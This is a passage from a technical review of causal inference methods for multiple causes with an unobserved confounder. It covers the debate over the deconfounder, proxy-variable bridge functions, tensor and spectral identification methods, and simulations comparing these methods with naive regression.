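| Collider that precedes the causes | A project's early rating depends on the agent's contacts, which bring in the star, and on the script, which affects revenue | Makes contacts and script quality correlated, which creates confounding |

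Wang and Blei do not recommend the method when causes affect one another, and their critics agree. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, consider this an important limitation because such effects may be common. In the film data, for instance, casting Sean Connery as James Bond may have influenced the casting of Bernard Lee as M.

The other three kinds each involve only one star in these examples, so Wang and Blei rely on their proof that a pinpointed substitute cannot contain single-cause variables. The substitute also cannot contain a mediator or collider that several causes affect, because adjusting for it would make the causes dependent.

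Ogburn and colleagues answered that the substitute could include a function of a single cause, and that this function might equal a mediator. Wang and Blei exclude this in their proof by requiring that the latent variable not fully determine any cause, and that no part of the latent variable determine another part.

Under these conditions, Wang and Blei's reply holds in the limit of infinitely many causes. Some contamination remains when the number is finite, so a researcher with only a handful of causes can't rely on the proof. In the earlier example where a variable S affects only the first cause, the estimated substitute's correlation with S is about 0.17 with three causes and 0.005 with 100.

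The substitute may also miss part of a shared confounder. Ogburn and colleagues suppose that, among units with the same Z, a confounder U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. U is then the sum of two independent parts: V, which is either 0 or 0.5, and W, which is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If one cause depends only on V and another only on W, they are independent given Z, even though U affects both causes and the outcome. This is a gap in the argument that a missed confounder must make the causes rise and fall together.

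Ogburn and colleagues call their example pathological, and Wang and Blei again reply that a pinpointed substitute cannot split a confounder in this way. Imai and Jiang argue more generally that one can often divide a shared confounder into parts that each affect one cause, or combine several single-cause confounders into one variable with several components. To decide whether there are any unobserved single-cause confounders, a researcher therefore needs some knowledge of the causal relationships that the data on the causes do not supply.

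### One cause at a time, or all together

The original theory required each cause on its own to be independent of the potential outcomes, given some variable. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, show that this condition is too weak. For example, suppose that two actors each appear in half of all films, independently of each other. Suppose also that the revenue each film would earn with some fixed cast is high for films that actually have exactly one of the two actors and low for the others.

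Knowing whether the first actor is in a film then gives no information about this potential revenue, and neither does knowing whether the second is, but knowing both reveals it completely. Each cause therefore passes the test on its own. Because the causes are already independent, a factor model with an irrelevant latent variable fits them perfectly, and adjusting for that variable leaves all the confounding in place.

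In the 2020 restatement, Wang and Blei reply that the causes do not pinpoint an irrelevant variable. They add that a second version of the counterexample violates the new Assumption 1, which requires all the causes together to be independent of the potential outcomes. But they acknowledge in a footnote that this version satisfies the original condition. The counterexample was therefore correct about the condition published in 2019, and the restatement answers it by adopting a stronger condition.

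Ogburn and colleagues accept that the two new assumptions are sufficient and call the result "unsurprising and uncontroversial". The restatement assumes that the separator removes the confounding, which in the original argument was supposed to follow from independence among the causes.

The two sides still disagree about why methods of this kind sometimes work. Ogburn and colleagues accept that they can work in genetics, where ancestry affects both the genetic variants and the disease. They think the latent variable succeeds because it captures this common structure, and that the independence it produces among the variants is only a by-product. Wang and Blei maintain that independence itself matters because it rules out mediators and colliders that several causes affect from the substitute. That is true, but whether the substitute contains every confounder still depends on Assumption 1.

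### A function of the causes in place of the confounder

Imai and Jiang also object to treating the estimated substitute as the confounder. The estimate, ẑ = E(Z | A), is a function of the causes. The researcher learns this function more precisely as the number of units grows, but the substitute does not converge to the confounder, because the confounder still varies among units with the same causes.

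Once we fix the causes at a, the substitute has only one possible value. Adding it to the mean outcome therefore changes nothing:

E(Y | A = a, ẑ) = E(Y | A = a)

Wang and Blei originally stated the positivity assumption for the true confounder, but Imai and Jiang note that the adjustment uses the estimated confounder, for which positivity generally fails. They also find a weakness in Theorem 6, which requires the observed mean outcome to be the sum of a function of the causes and a function of the substitute. Because the substitute is itself a function of the causes, whether the mean can be split this way depends on which factor model the researcher chose.

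Wang and Blei reply that, with pinpointing, the function and the confounder are the same variable. They agree with Ogburn and colleagues that this makes the confounding "effectively observed", and regard it as the basis of the method. This answers the objection about convergence in the limit, but Imai and Jiang's description remains correct for any finite number of noisy causes. On positivity, the restatement concedes the point and says this is why the identification theorems need further assumptions.

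Ogburn and colleagues add that a confounder comes before the causes, whereas a function of the causes comes after them. The two can match only in data where no one has intervened on the causes. If a producer puts the cast of a comedy into a spy film, the film is still a spy film, but the function that used to identify its genre from the cast now gives the wrong genre.

In an April 2020 update, they argue that pinpointing makes the original theorems fail even though unconfoundedness now holds. The statement of Theorem 6 and the proofs of Theorems 6 and 7 use E(Y | A = a, Z = z), the mean outcome at given values of both the causes and the substitute. If Z equals f(A), this mean is undefined unless z = f(a). They compare it to the mean of Y when A = 1 and A² = 10, which no parametric model can define.

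Theorem 6 can still hold despite this objection if we apply its additive form only to the potential outcomes. The mean revenue that spy films would have earned with a comedy cast is meaningful, even if no such film exists. If the confounder and the causes also have additive effects for such combinations, the slopes within each region of cause values still give the effect of changing all the causes. Ogburn and colleagues themselves called the theorem "largely correct" in January 2020 because of its strong parametric assumptions. But we must then assume additivity for combinations of cast and genre that never occur, and no dataset of this kind can test that assumption.

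## Extra structure that restores identification

D'Amour's impossibility theorem shows that the observed data don't determine how the outcome varies with the confounder among units that have the same causes. A researcher can identify this relationship by using a variable known not to affect the outcome or by restricting the form of the outcome model. Neither approach requires knowing the confounder's value for each unit.

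### Two proxies with different roles

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that two proxies can be enough when there is a single treatment T. The proxies, Z and W, have to meet different conditions:

- Z is independent of the outcome given the confounder and the treatment. It may affect the treatment, but it may not affect the outcome in any other way.
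- W is independent of Z and of the treatment given the confounder. It may affect the outcome, but it may neither affect the treatment nor respond to it.

In the college example, Z could be an admission test that employers never see. W could be a reference from a school-holiday job, which employers may read but colleges do not.

The method, known as proximal causal inference, looks for a bridge function h(W, T) whose average at each value of the confounder equals the mean outcome there:

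E(Y | U, T) = E[ h(W, T) | U ]

Averaging both sides over the whole population gives E[Y(t)] = E[h(W, t)], so a researcher who knows h needs only the distribution of W.

Suppose that half the population has high ability (U = 1), and that W = 1 for 80% of these people and 20% of the rest. Among graduates, 60% of high-ability people and 30% of the others become high earners. The bridge function for graduates then solves

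0.8 h(0) + 0.2 h(1) = 0.3

0.2 h(0) + 0.8 h(1) = 0.6

which gives h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = 0.7. Half the population has W = 1, so the mean of h is 0.45. This equals the adjusted mean, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6.

If everyone attended college and employers ignored the reference, 54% of people with W = 1 would be high earners, compared with 36% of those with W = 0. The bridge function widens this contrast to make up for the errors in W, so its value h(1) = 0.7 is not a prediction for people with W = 1.

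These equations involve ability, which the researcher cannot see. The second proxy gets round this. Averaging the definition of h over people with the same Z and T gives

E(Y | Z, T) = E[ h(W, T) | Z, T ]

and every term in this equation except h is observable. Suppose that 90% of the graduates who passed the admission test have high ability, compared with 60% of the other graduates. The researcher does not know these figures but sees their consequences:

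| Graduates | Share with W = 1 | Share of high earners |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test (Z = 1) | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Did not pass (Z = 0) | 0.56 | 0.48 |

A difference of 0.18 in W corresponds to a difference of 0.09 in the outcome, so h(1) − h(0) = 0.5, and h(0) is again 0.2. The researcher never learns how accurate either proxy is. Ordinary adjustment for Z would give an estimate between 0.48 and 0.57, which is too high because both groups of graduates have more ability than the population. The bridge function extrapolates beyond the two groups to get 4/3 × 0.48 − 1/3 × 0.57 = 0.45.

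D'Amour's theorem does not apply here because Z, unlike a list of causes, is associated with the confounder among people with the same treatment but has no direct effect on the outcome.

### Completeness and unstable equations

Completeness guarantees that any h that solves the observable equation also solves the hidden one. It requires that, for each treatment value, the only function g with E[g(U) | Z, T] = 0 at every value of Z is g = 0. In the binary example, this means that the admission test must be informative about ability both among graduates and among non-graduates. If ability had three levels, a pass-or-fail test would give only two equations for three unknowns, so Z needs at least as many categories as U.

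A bridge function also has to exist. Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser (2025), in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification*, complain that researchers usually just assume it does. For categorical data, they say that one exists if the distributions of W at different values of Z are linearly independent, which requires W to have at least as many categories as Z.

If all the variables are categorical and the researcher knows how many values U has, the table of W against Z shows whether these conditions hold. For continuous variables, no data can verify completeness in general. Guo and colleagues note that if Z has more dimensions than U, any distribution that violates completeness is arbitrarily close to distributions that satisfy it. Exact failure may therefore be rare, but near-failure is a practical problem. If 76% of one group of graduates and 74% of the other had high ability, the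 bridge function would be estimated from differences of only 1.2 percentage points in W and 0.6 points in the outcome, and small sampling errors could exceed both.

The linear case shows the same trade-off. If all the variables are normally distributed and all relationships are linear, two regressions are enough. Let a_Z and a_T be the coefficients when we regress the outcome on Z and T, and let b_Z and b_T be the coefficients when we regress W on them. The effect of treatment is

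a_T − a_Z · b_T / b_Z

Z has no effect on the outcome, so a_Z consists entirely of confounding, and we can use the regression for W to convert it into the confounding in a_T. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5 and a noise variance of 5, adjusting directly for two proxies leaves a bias of 0.38. Using the same two proxies in separate roles removes the bias if the sample is large enough. But b_Z is only 0.13 here, and dividing by it magnifies sampling error.

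Kottler and Cochran report that applied researchers seldom use proximal inference, although health records contain many possible proxies. They mention two obstacles, the unstable equations and a lack of practical guidance. Sorting the proxies by role is also difficult. For example, a blood pressure reading that influences both the decision to admit a patient and the patient's later care fits neither role. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) adds that the choices of Z and W depend on each other, so one can only judge them as a pair.

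Researchers can also use a treatment-side bridge function, a function of Z that replaces the inverse treatment probability in a weighting estimator. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) generalises bridge functions to recover the joint distribution of outcome, proxies and covariates under an intervention, whereas earlier results covered only part of that distribution.

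### Some causes as proxies for others

D'Amour recommended collecting proxies when there are many causes. Wang and Blei (2021), in *A Proxy Variable View of Shared Confounding*, argue that some of the causes can serve as proxies for estimating the effects of others. They divide the causes into three sets: those whose effects the researcher wants to estimate, a set that serves as W, and a set that serves as Z. Z must not affect the outcome, but any of the causes might, so Wang and Blei require only that some function of the third set be independent of the outcome, given the confounder and the other causes.

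The simplest such function is a cause that has no effect on the outcome. Wang and Blei also suggest a meal in which bread and butter bring joy only together, where the function records whether exactly one of them is present. This example does not quite meet the formal condition, because a meal with exactly one of them never contains both, while other meals may. The difference between the amounts of pizza and burgers a person eats does meet it if body fat depends only on the total and, among people with the same lifestyle, the two amounts are independent and normal with equal variance. Among those people, the difference is then independent of the total.

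Wang and Blei do not require the researcher to know the function, but its existence alone does not determine the effects. In an invented example, four causes each equal U plus independent noise, and U and the noise all have variance 1:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of causes 1 and 2 (each) | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of causes 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of the confounder | 2 | 7 |
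| Noise variance of the outcome | 10 | 1 |

In both worlds, causes 1 and 2 have a covariance of 4 with the outcome, causes 3 and 4 have a covariance of 5, and the outcome has a variance of 28. If all the variables are normal, no amount of data can distinguish the worlds. The effect of cause 3 is 1 in one world and 0 in the other, even though each world contains two causes with no effect, which Wang and Blei consider enough to identify every individual effect. Knowing that cause 1 has no effect restores identification, because it rules out World 2. Wang and Blei's theorem on the deconfounder's estimates also requires that the fitted outcome model not depend on the chosen function, and a researcher can impose this only by knowing the function.

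A 2021 simulation with three causes compared the deconfounder with naive regression, which includes all the causes but no substitute confounder. When the confounder was normally distributed, the deconfounder's error stayed low as confounding grew stronger, while naive regression's error rose quickly. The deconfounder did consistently worse than naive regression when the confounder was uniformly distributed, which violated completeness.

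### One auxiliary variable

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding*, combine a factor model with an auxiliary variable Z that does not affect the outcome given the causes and the confounder. They do not need a second proxy because the factor model supplies the distribution of U for each combination of causes and Z. The outcome model is then the solution of

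E(Y | A, Z) = E[ E(Y | U, A) | A, Z ]

This equation determines q, the free cell in the earlier table of films with cast a. Suppose a database contains early genre labels that are often wrong and that audiences never see. Half of the 1,000 films with cast a are labeled "action". Of these, 8% really are action films and 60.6% make a profit. Of the other half, 2% are action films and 59.4% make a profit. The labeled half has 6 percentage points more action films and 1.2 points more profitable films, so the profit rate must be 1.2 / 0.06 = 20 points higher for action films than for other films (79% compared with 59%). If every film had this cast, the profit rate would be 0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.65. Without the labels, it could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.71.

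The answer is unique but hard to estimate, because with 500 films in each half, the standard error of the 1.2-point difference is about 3 points.

The method needs completeness in Z and a factor model that determines the joint distribution of U and the causes up to a one-to-one transformation of U. In a linear model with q confounders, it needs at least 2q + 1 causes, and each confounder must affect at least three of them. One auxiliary variable can be enough for one confounder, whereas conventional instrumental-variable methods need at least one instrument per cause. The method also works with a finite number of causes and avoids the positivity problem of a pinpointed substitute, because it never estimates an individual unit's confounder.

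### When most causes have no effect

Miao, Hu and colleagues also prove that the effects can be identified without an auxiliary variable if the confounder affects c of the causes and at most (c − q)/2 of these affect the outcome. The researcher doesn't have to know which ones do.

With one confounder and three causes, the effects can be identified if at most one cause has an effect. Suppose that the loadings are equal, as in the earlier table of four indistinguishable worlds, and that naive regression gives coefficients of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Confounding adds the same amount to each coefficient. At least two causes have no effect, so their coefficients equal that amount. It must therefore be 0.5, the only value that appears twice, and the effects are 1, 0 and 0. With more causes and unequal loadings, a robust regression can separate the effects from the confounding by treating the causes that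 have effects as outliers.

The majority rule can also be badly wrong. In the earlier table, naive regression gives each cause a coefficient of 1.5. The rule would select the world in which no cause has an effect, even if each true effect were 1. The assumption that most causes have no effect is reasonable for a genetic study, where most variants probably have no effect on a given disease. It is hard to defend for film casts, because studios hire actors they expect to raise revenue.

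In simulations from 2020, the confounders affected seven causes. The method had little bias when two of the seven causes affected the outcome. When four affected it, two of them only slightly, the method's bias could be larger or smaller than that of naive regression. The method was also biased if the researcher specified one confounder when there were two.

Miao, Hu and colleagues then studied the effect of 17 genes' activity on weight in 227 mice, using five genetic variants as auxiliary variables. Naive regression and both of their methods found significant effects for the same four genes. The auxiliary-variable method found four more, and the majority rule suggested one other. However, a significance test rejected the one-factor model that both methods used, so the additional findings are uncertain.

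More recent work also relies on sparse effects. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* selects the causes with non-zero effects as part of the estimation, and tests the method on simulated and genetic data. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (Miao, 2025) drops the factor model, so the causes may affect one another, but it requires a dataset with several outcomes that share the confounder.

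In the linear version with one confounder, the coefficient of cause k in a regression for outcome p is

β_kp + δ_k α_p

where β_kp is the causal effect, δ_k measures the link between the cause and the confounder, and α_p is the confounder's effect on the outcome. For causes that affect neither of two outcomes, the ratio of the two coefficients is always the same. If most causes are of this kind, the most common ratio reveals how strongly the confounder affects one outcome relative to the other. A similar comparison across outcomes then gives δ_k for each cause. Miao assumes that any two outcomes together have no more than half of the treatments as causes, and that each treatment affects at most half of the outcomes.

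Smoking violates this assumption because it causes so many diseases. Miao suggests measuring exposures more finely, since tobacco smoke has more than 7,000 constituents, some of which are linked to particular cancers.

### The shape of a binary outcome

Kong, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Identifiability of causal effects with multiple causes and a binary outcome*, use no auxiliary variables and allow every cause to have an effect. They assume normally distributed causes, one normal confounder that affects at least three of them, and a yes-or-no outcome with

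P(Y = 1 | A, U) = G(α + βᵀA + γU)

where G is a known curve, such as the logistic. The researcher must also know, for at least one cause, whether the confounder moves that cause and the outcome in the same direction. Under these conditions, the data determine the effects unless G is the normal distribution function, as in a probit model, or a step function.

The proof depends on how the confounder distorts the curve G. Among units with the same causes, U still varies normally, and averaging over this variation blurs G. If G is logistic, the blurred curve is no longer exactly logistic, and the strength of the confounder can be recovered from the amount of distortion. In a probit model, G is a normal curve, and blurring it produces another normal curve, so its shape doesn't show how strong the confounder is.

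Identification therefore depends on the exact shape of G, which researchers usually choose for convenience. After rescaling, logistic and probit curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, yet the effects are identified with only one of them. In numerical tests, Kong and colleagues found that their estimates outperformed naive regression under the stated conditions and were robust to some errors in the outcome model. They still warn that identification depends on these parametric assumptions. The result does not generally extend to several confounders, because the loadings are then determined only up to a rotation.

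### Categorical confounders and three-way tables

A matrix factorisation can always rotate its factors, but three-way tables are more restrictive. If U has K possible values and three variables are independent given U, their joint distribution is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = Σ_u P(u) P(x₁ | u) P(x₂ | u) P(x₃ | u)

Tensor decomposition splits the table on the left into the K products on the right. By a theorem that Kruskal published in 1977, the split is unique, apart from the labels of the classes, if

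2K + 2 ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃

Here k₁ is the largest number such that any k₁ of the K distributions of x₁ are linearly independent, and k₂ and k₃ are the same for x₂ and x₃. With two classes, k₁ + k₂ + k₃ must be 6, so each variable must have a different distribution in each class.

For a single treatment, the three variables can be two proxies and the outcome, among people with the same treatment. Guo and colleagues explain that this approach recovers the distribution of the confounder and how the outcome depends on it, which a bridge function in general does not. It also requires stronger independence assumptions, since W may no longer affect the outcome directly.

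With many causes and no proxies, three of the causes can serve as the table's variables, but the decomposition then recovers only what D'Amour's theorem already assumes is known. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* therefore also restricts the outcome model. Within each class u, the mean outcome must be a sum of known functions of the causes with unknown weights, such as a straight line.

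Suppose there are two classes, and the causes are normal with equal variances within each class. The probability of belonging to one class is then an S-shaped function of the causes. If the causes have linear effects, a regression can separate those effects from the S-curve. In D'Amour's linear example, the expected confounder was a linear function of the causes, so no regression could separate its effect from theirs. Even with two classes, an S-shaped effect of the causes themselves would look like confounding.

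The same paper also covers a single treatment with three or more proxies. These proxies may all affect both the treatment and the outcome, so the researcher does not have to sort them into roles. They do have to be independent given the class, which is most plausible when they come from separate processes, such as medical images and clinical notes. The estimation has three steps:

1. Decompose the joint distribution of the proxies, and calculate each person's class probabilities.
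2. Fit a treatment model for each class, and update the probabilities using the treatment that each person received.
3. Regress the outcome on the chosen functions of treatment and proxies, each multiplied by the class probabilities.

The paper gives finite-sample bounds on the error of the resulting average effect, which earlier theory for the deconfounder did not provide. The bounds assume the number of classes is known. In an application to maternal smoking and birth weight, the method found three classes, which the authors interpret as socio-economic groups. A more general theorem relaxes the parametric form of the outcome model, but the paper gives no algorithm for estimation in that case.

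### Treatment effects as eigenvalues

Virk, Mazaheri and Wu (2026), in *The Spectral Structure of Latent Treatment Effects*, recover the effect in each hidden class without decomposing a three-way table. They use two proxy vectors in the roles of Z and W, but they also require that W not affect the outcome. For each treatment value t, they compute two matrices of averages:

M_t = E(Z Wᵀ | T = t) and N_t = E(Z Wᵀ Y | T = t)

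If each proxy vector has exactly as many components as there are classes, the eigenvalues of the matrix M_t⁻¹N_t are the classes' mean outcomes under treatment t. The matrices for treated and untreated people have the same eigenvectors, so the eigenvalues of their difference are the treatment effects in the classes.

We can check this with the college example by pairing each proxy with a constant 1. For graduates, M_t⁻¹N_t has the rows (0.2, −0.08) and (0.5, 0.7). Its eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.6, the shares of high earners in the two ability classes. Its first column, 0.2 and 0.5, gives the coefficients of the earlier bridge function, h(W) = 0.2 + 0.5W. If 20% of non-graduates in each class were high earners, the graduates' matrix minus the non-graduates' matrix would have eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.4, so college would raise the chance of high earnings by 10 percentage points for one class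 and 40 for the other. The bridge function gives only the average, 25 points.

The method doesn't need a parametric outcome model because the proxies provide the missing information. The confounder must be categorical, and the proxies must have separate roles and be rich enough to distinguish all its classes. Every class must contain both treated and untreated people. Recovering the size of each class also requires that no two classes have the same effect.

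Virk and colleagues prove that the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, with a larger constant when the proxies barely distinguish the classes. If the proxies have more components than there are classes, the method first reduces them to the directions that carry information about the classes. In simulations with extra components, this made the estimates much more stable than those of an earlier method that computes the moments of the effects one after another. All the simulated data came from the assumed model, and the number of classes was known. With real data, large imaginary parts in the estimated eigenvalues would suggest that the sample is too small or the model is wrong.

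## Does a substitute improve on regression with all the observed causes?

Naive regression uses all the observed causes and ignores the confounder. The deconfounder computes a substitute for the confounder from the same causes, so this extra step is worthwhile only if it makes the effect estimates more accurate. In 2019, Wang and Blei reported that the deconfounder gave more accurate estimates than naive regression for smoking and genetics, and more sensible results for film revenue.

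### The results reported in 2019

The smoking study used 1987 survey records of 9,708 Americans. The causes were marital status and cumulative exposure to smoking. Wang and Blei simulated medical expenses from a linear model and hid the confounder, the age at which a person last smoked. The table gives the total errors for the two effects.

| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
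|---|---|---|---|
| Naive regression | 0.242 | 0.003 | 0.245 |
| Deconfounder, linear factor model | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.248 |
| Deconfounder, quadratic factor model with one latent dimension | 0.116 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Deconfounder, quadratic factor model with three latent dimensions | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.225 |
| Adjustment for the true confounder | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

The best version halved the squared bias, but its higher variance cancelled nearly half of that gain. Adjusting for the true confounder should have left no bias, because the simulated model was linear. The approximate fitting method may therefore account for some of the error in every row. When Wang and Blei added a third cause that depended on marital status, the best version had almost the same error as naive regression (0.418 versus 0.419).

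In the genetic simulations, 1,000 to 5,000 people each had 100,000 variants, and 99% of the variants had no effect on the trait. Hidden groups based on people's genotypes also affected the trait. Most versions of the deconfounder had smaller errors than naive regression. In a simple worked example, the root-mean-square error of the estimated effects fell from 0.50 to 0.41.

When noise made up 70% of the trait's variance, the deconfounder often beat even a regression that included the true groups. Better control of the groups can't explain that. The deconfounder may have done better because it pulled the estimates towards zero, where nearly all the true effects were.

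The film study covered 2,828 films and 901 actors, and the true effects were unknown. Wang and Blei argued that a causal model should predict better than a purely predictive one when the test films differ in kind from the training films. They held out 10% of the non-English films and, in a separate test, 10% of the films in uncommon genres. The deconfounder predicted revenue better than naive regression in both tests, but slightly worse on films held out at random. This is weak evidence about causal effects, because the held-out films still had the casts their producers chose.

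The changes in the estimates looked sensible. The deconfounder lowered the estimates for the casts of series such as *X-Men* and *The Avengers*, and raised them for actors who often appear in smaller films, such as Stanley Tucci and Willem Dafoe.

In *Naive regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2023) repeated every deconfounder analysis for which they could get the data, including the medical deconfounder, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 for estimating drug effects from health records. Zhang and colleagues had reported two simulations. One was based on a single dataset, and in the other the deconfounder was only slightly more accurate than naive regression.

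### The bias of naive regression

Imai and Jiang had pointed out that a substitute computed from the causes adds no information to them. In a 2020 draft of their paper, Grimmer and colleagues therefore first work out how well regression on the causes alone performs.

Suppose there are k independent confounders Z, each with variance 1, and m causes:

A = θᵀZ + ε_A

Y = βᵀA + γᵀZ + ε_Y

Here θ holds the loadings, with one row per confounder and one column per cause, and the noise in each cause has variance σ². The covariance matrix of the causes is then θᵀθ + σ²I, and their covariances with the outcome are

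(θᵀθ + σ²I)β + θᵀγ

With unlimited data, naive regression multiplies these covariances by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives

β + (θᵀθ + σ²I)⁻¹θᵀγ

The second term is the bias. It consists of the weights that best predict the confounders' contribution to the outcome, γᵀZ, from the causes. With one confounder, the bias for cause j is

θ_j γ / (σ² + θ₁² + … + θ_m²)

If all the loadings, the noise variance and γ equal 1, this is 1/(1 + m) for every cause, so it is 0.25 with 3 causes and about 0.01 with 100.

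As in the earlier linear example with 99 causes, the gain applies to changing one cause, not all of them together. With m causes, the estimated effect of raising every cause by one unit is off by m/(1 + m), or 0.99 for 100 causes.

### Strong infinite confounding

More causes reduce the bias only if they keep adding information about the confounder. Grimmer and colleagues call the required condition strong infinite confounding. It holds if, for each confounder, the sum of its squared loadings (the corresponding diagonal element of θθᵀ) grows without limit as causes are added.

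The next table gives the bias for the first cause, whose loading is 1, when the later loadings stay constant or shrink. The noise variance and γ are again 1.

| Number of causes | All loadings equal 1 | Loading of cause j is 1/√j | Loading of cause j is 1/j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The condition holds in the first two cases, although the bias falls very slowly in the second. In the third case, the sum of squared loadings never exceeds 1.65, so the bias levels off at 0.38. Grimmer and colleagues prove that pinpointing requires strong infinite confounding, so each confounder must affect an unlimited number of causes. A confounder that affects fifty causes is as much of a problem as one that affects a single cause.

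With several confounders, the condition in the 2020 draft is not quite sufficient. Suppose two confounders each have a loading of 1 on every cause, except that the second has a loading of 2 on the first cause. Suppose also that only the second confounder affects the outcome, with an effect of 1, and that the noise variance is 1. Both sums of squares grow without limit as causes are added, but the bias for the first cause is exactly 1/3 however many there are. This is because the other causes depend only on the sum of the two confounders, so they provide no information about the difference between them. Additional causes must therefore keep providing information that distinguishes the confounders, as the proxies do in matrix factorisation.

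### Penalties, sampling and subsets

In the linear model, the substitute is a weighted sum of the causes, so it is perfectly collinear with them and a regression on both has no unique solution. The 2019 studies avoided this problem in two ways, and a third follows from the deconfounder's Theorem 7.

One way is to penalise large coefficients. Any penalty, however small, determines how the regression divides the association with the outcome between the causes and the substitute. In the example with one confounder and unit loadings, the causes' average coefficient in the penalised regression is (m + 1)/(m + 2) times their average naive coefficient. The table shows the results for three causes with equal effects.

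| True effect of each cause | Naive regression | Penalised deconfounder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.25 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −0.60 |

The penalised version's estimate matches a true effect of 1 only by coincidence, because the penalty shrinks the estimates by 20% whether confounding is strong, weak or absent. This shrinkage improves the estimates if confounding has inflated them by a similar amount and makes them worse otherwise. With 100 causes, the estimates shrink by only 1%, so they are almost the same as those from naive regression.

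The second way is to draw the substitute at random from its posterior distribution, which breaks the collinearity by adding noise. Once the regression includes the causes, this noise doesn't help predict the outcome, so with unlimited data the substitute's coefficient is zero. The estimates then have the same bias as naive regression. In a finite sample, they are also less stable.

The third way is to include the substitute and only some of the causes. Grimmer and colleagues call this the subset deconfounder. When there is one confounder and the loadings are equal, the substitute is proportional to the sum of all the causes. Consider two people with the same substitute, one of whom has a value of the first cause that is one unit higher. The other causes of that person must add up to one unit less. The regression attributes the whole difference in outcome to the first cause, so it estimates

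β₁ − (average effect of the other causes)

This error does not depend on how strongly the confounder affects the outcome, and adding causes does not remove it. If all the causes have the same effect, the subset deconfounder estimates that effect as zero.

Grimmer and colleagues simulated this case with strong confounding. The table gives the average RMSE.

| Method and true effects | 3 causes | 10 causes | 50 causes | 100 causes | 200 causes |
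|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for the true confounder | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Naive regression | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Subset deconfounder, every effect 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Subset deconfounder, every effect 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subset deconfounder, random effects with mean 1 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Subset deconfounder, effect of cause j is 1/j | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

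The subset version approaches the truth only in the last row, where the average effect of the other causes goes to zero. The ancestry correction of Price and colleagues is a regression of this kind. It should do well if most variants have no effect, or if about as many raise the trait as lower it. Both conditions are plausible in genetics, but they are assumptions about the effects the study is trying to estimate.

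Grimmer and colleagues extend the comparison to nonlinear models in which the confounder's effect adds to the effects of the causes. If the causes pinpoint the confounder and each has a constant effect, any deconfounder that converges to the true effects of a finite set of causes gives the same answer as a flexible enough naive regression. They also prove that, with a fixed number of causes, the deconfounder does not converge to the true effects in a broad range of models, because some uncertainty about the confounder always remains.

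### Repeating the simulations

These results apply to very large samples. A substitute might still help in smaller ones, so Grimmer and colleagues also repeated all six simulation designs from the 2019 papers on the deconfounder. Their results were less favourable to the deconfounder than the originals, mainly because they used more stable fitting methods and varied the settings.

In the first medical simulation, 1,000 patients take varying amounts of two drugs. A hidden confounder raises both amounts and the outcome. The first drug has no effect, and the second has an effect of 0.3. The bias formula predicts that naive regression will be off by 0.12 for the first drug and 0.16 for the second. Grimmer and colleagues simulated the data 1,000 times and found exactly these biases. The RMSEs were as follows.

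| Method | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Naive regression | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| Original medical deconfounder | 0.690 | 0.897 |
| Simplified deconfounder with a tuned penalty | 0.031 | 0.149 |
| Adjustment for the true confounder | 0.032 | 0.033 |

Near-collinearity made the original method so unstable that its estimates of the second drug's effect had a standard deviation of 0.88, almost three times the true effect. The original report used only one simulated dataset, which is therefore very little evidence of the method's accuracy.

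The penalty pulls the simplified version's estimates towards zero, which is the first drug's true effect, so the simplified version seems to match adjustment for the true confounder on that drug. When Grimmer and colleagues changed the true effect to −0.3, its error for the drug rose to 0.191. Its error for the second drug fell to 0.106, but overall it did slightly worse than naive regression.

A nonlinear example from the deconfounder's online tutorial shows how a substitute can help. There are two causes, and the outcome depends on their squares and on the square of the confounder:

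Y = 0.4 + 0.2A₁² + A₂² + 0.9Z² + noise

All three variables are normal, and each pair has a correlation of 0.4. With unlimited data, a regression on A₁² and A₂² alone estimates the coefficient of A₁² as 0.32 instead of the true 0.2. Adding the squared substitute gives exactly 0.2. The substitute is proportional to A₁ + A₂, so its square contains the product A₁A₂. In this model, only the confounder can make that product useful for predicting the outcome, so the product's coefficient shows how much confounding to subtract.

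The benefit disappears if the correlations are −0.4. The causes then vary most along A₁ − A₂, which becomes the substitute, although the best prediction of the confounder still depends on A₁ + A₂. The estimate of the first coefficient is 1.0, five times the true value. A regression that uses (A₁ + A₂)² gives the true value, 0.2, in both cases without a factor model. However, the researcher must know that the causes do not interact, because an interaction would also produce an A₁A₂ term.

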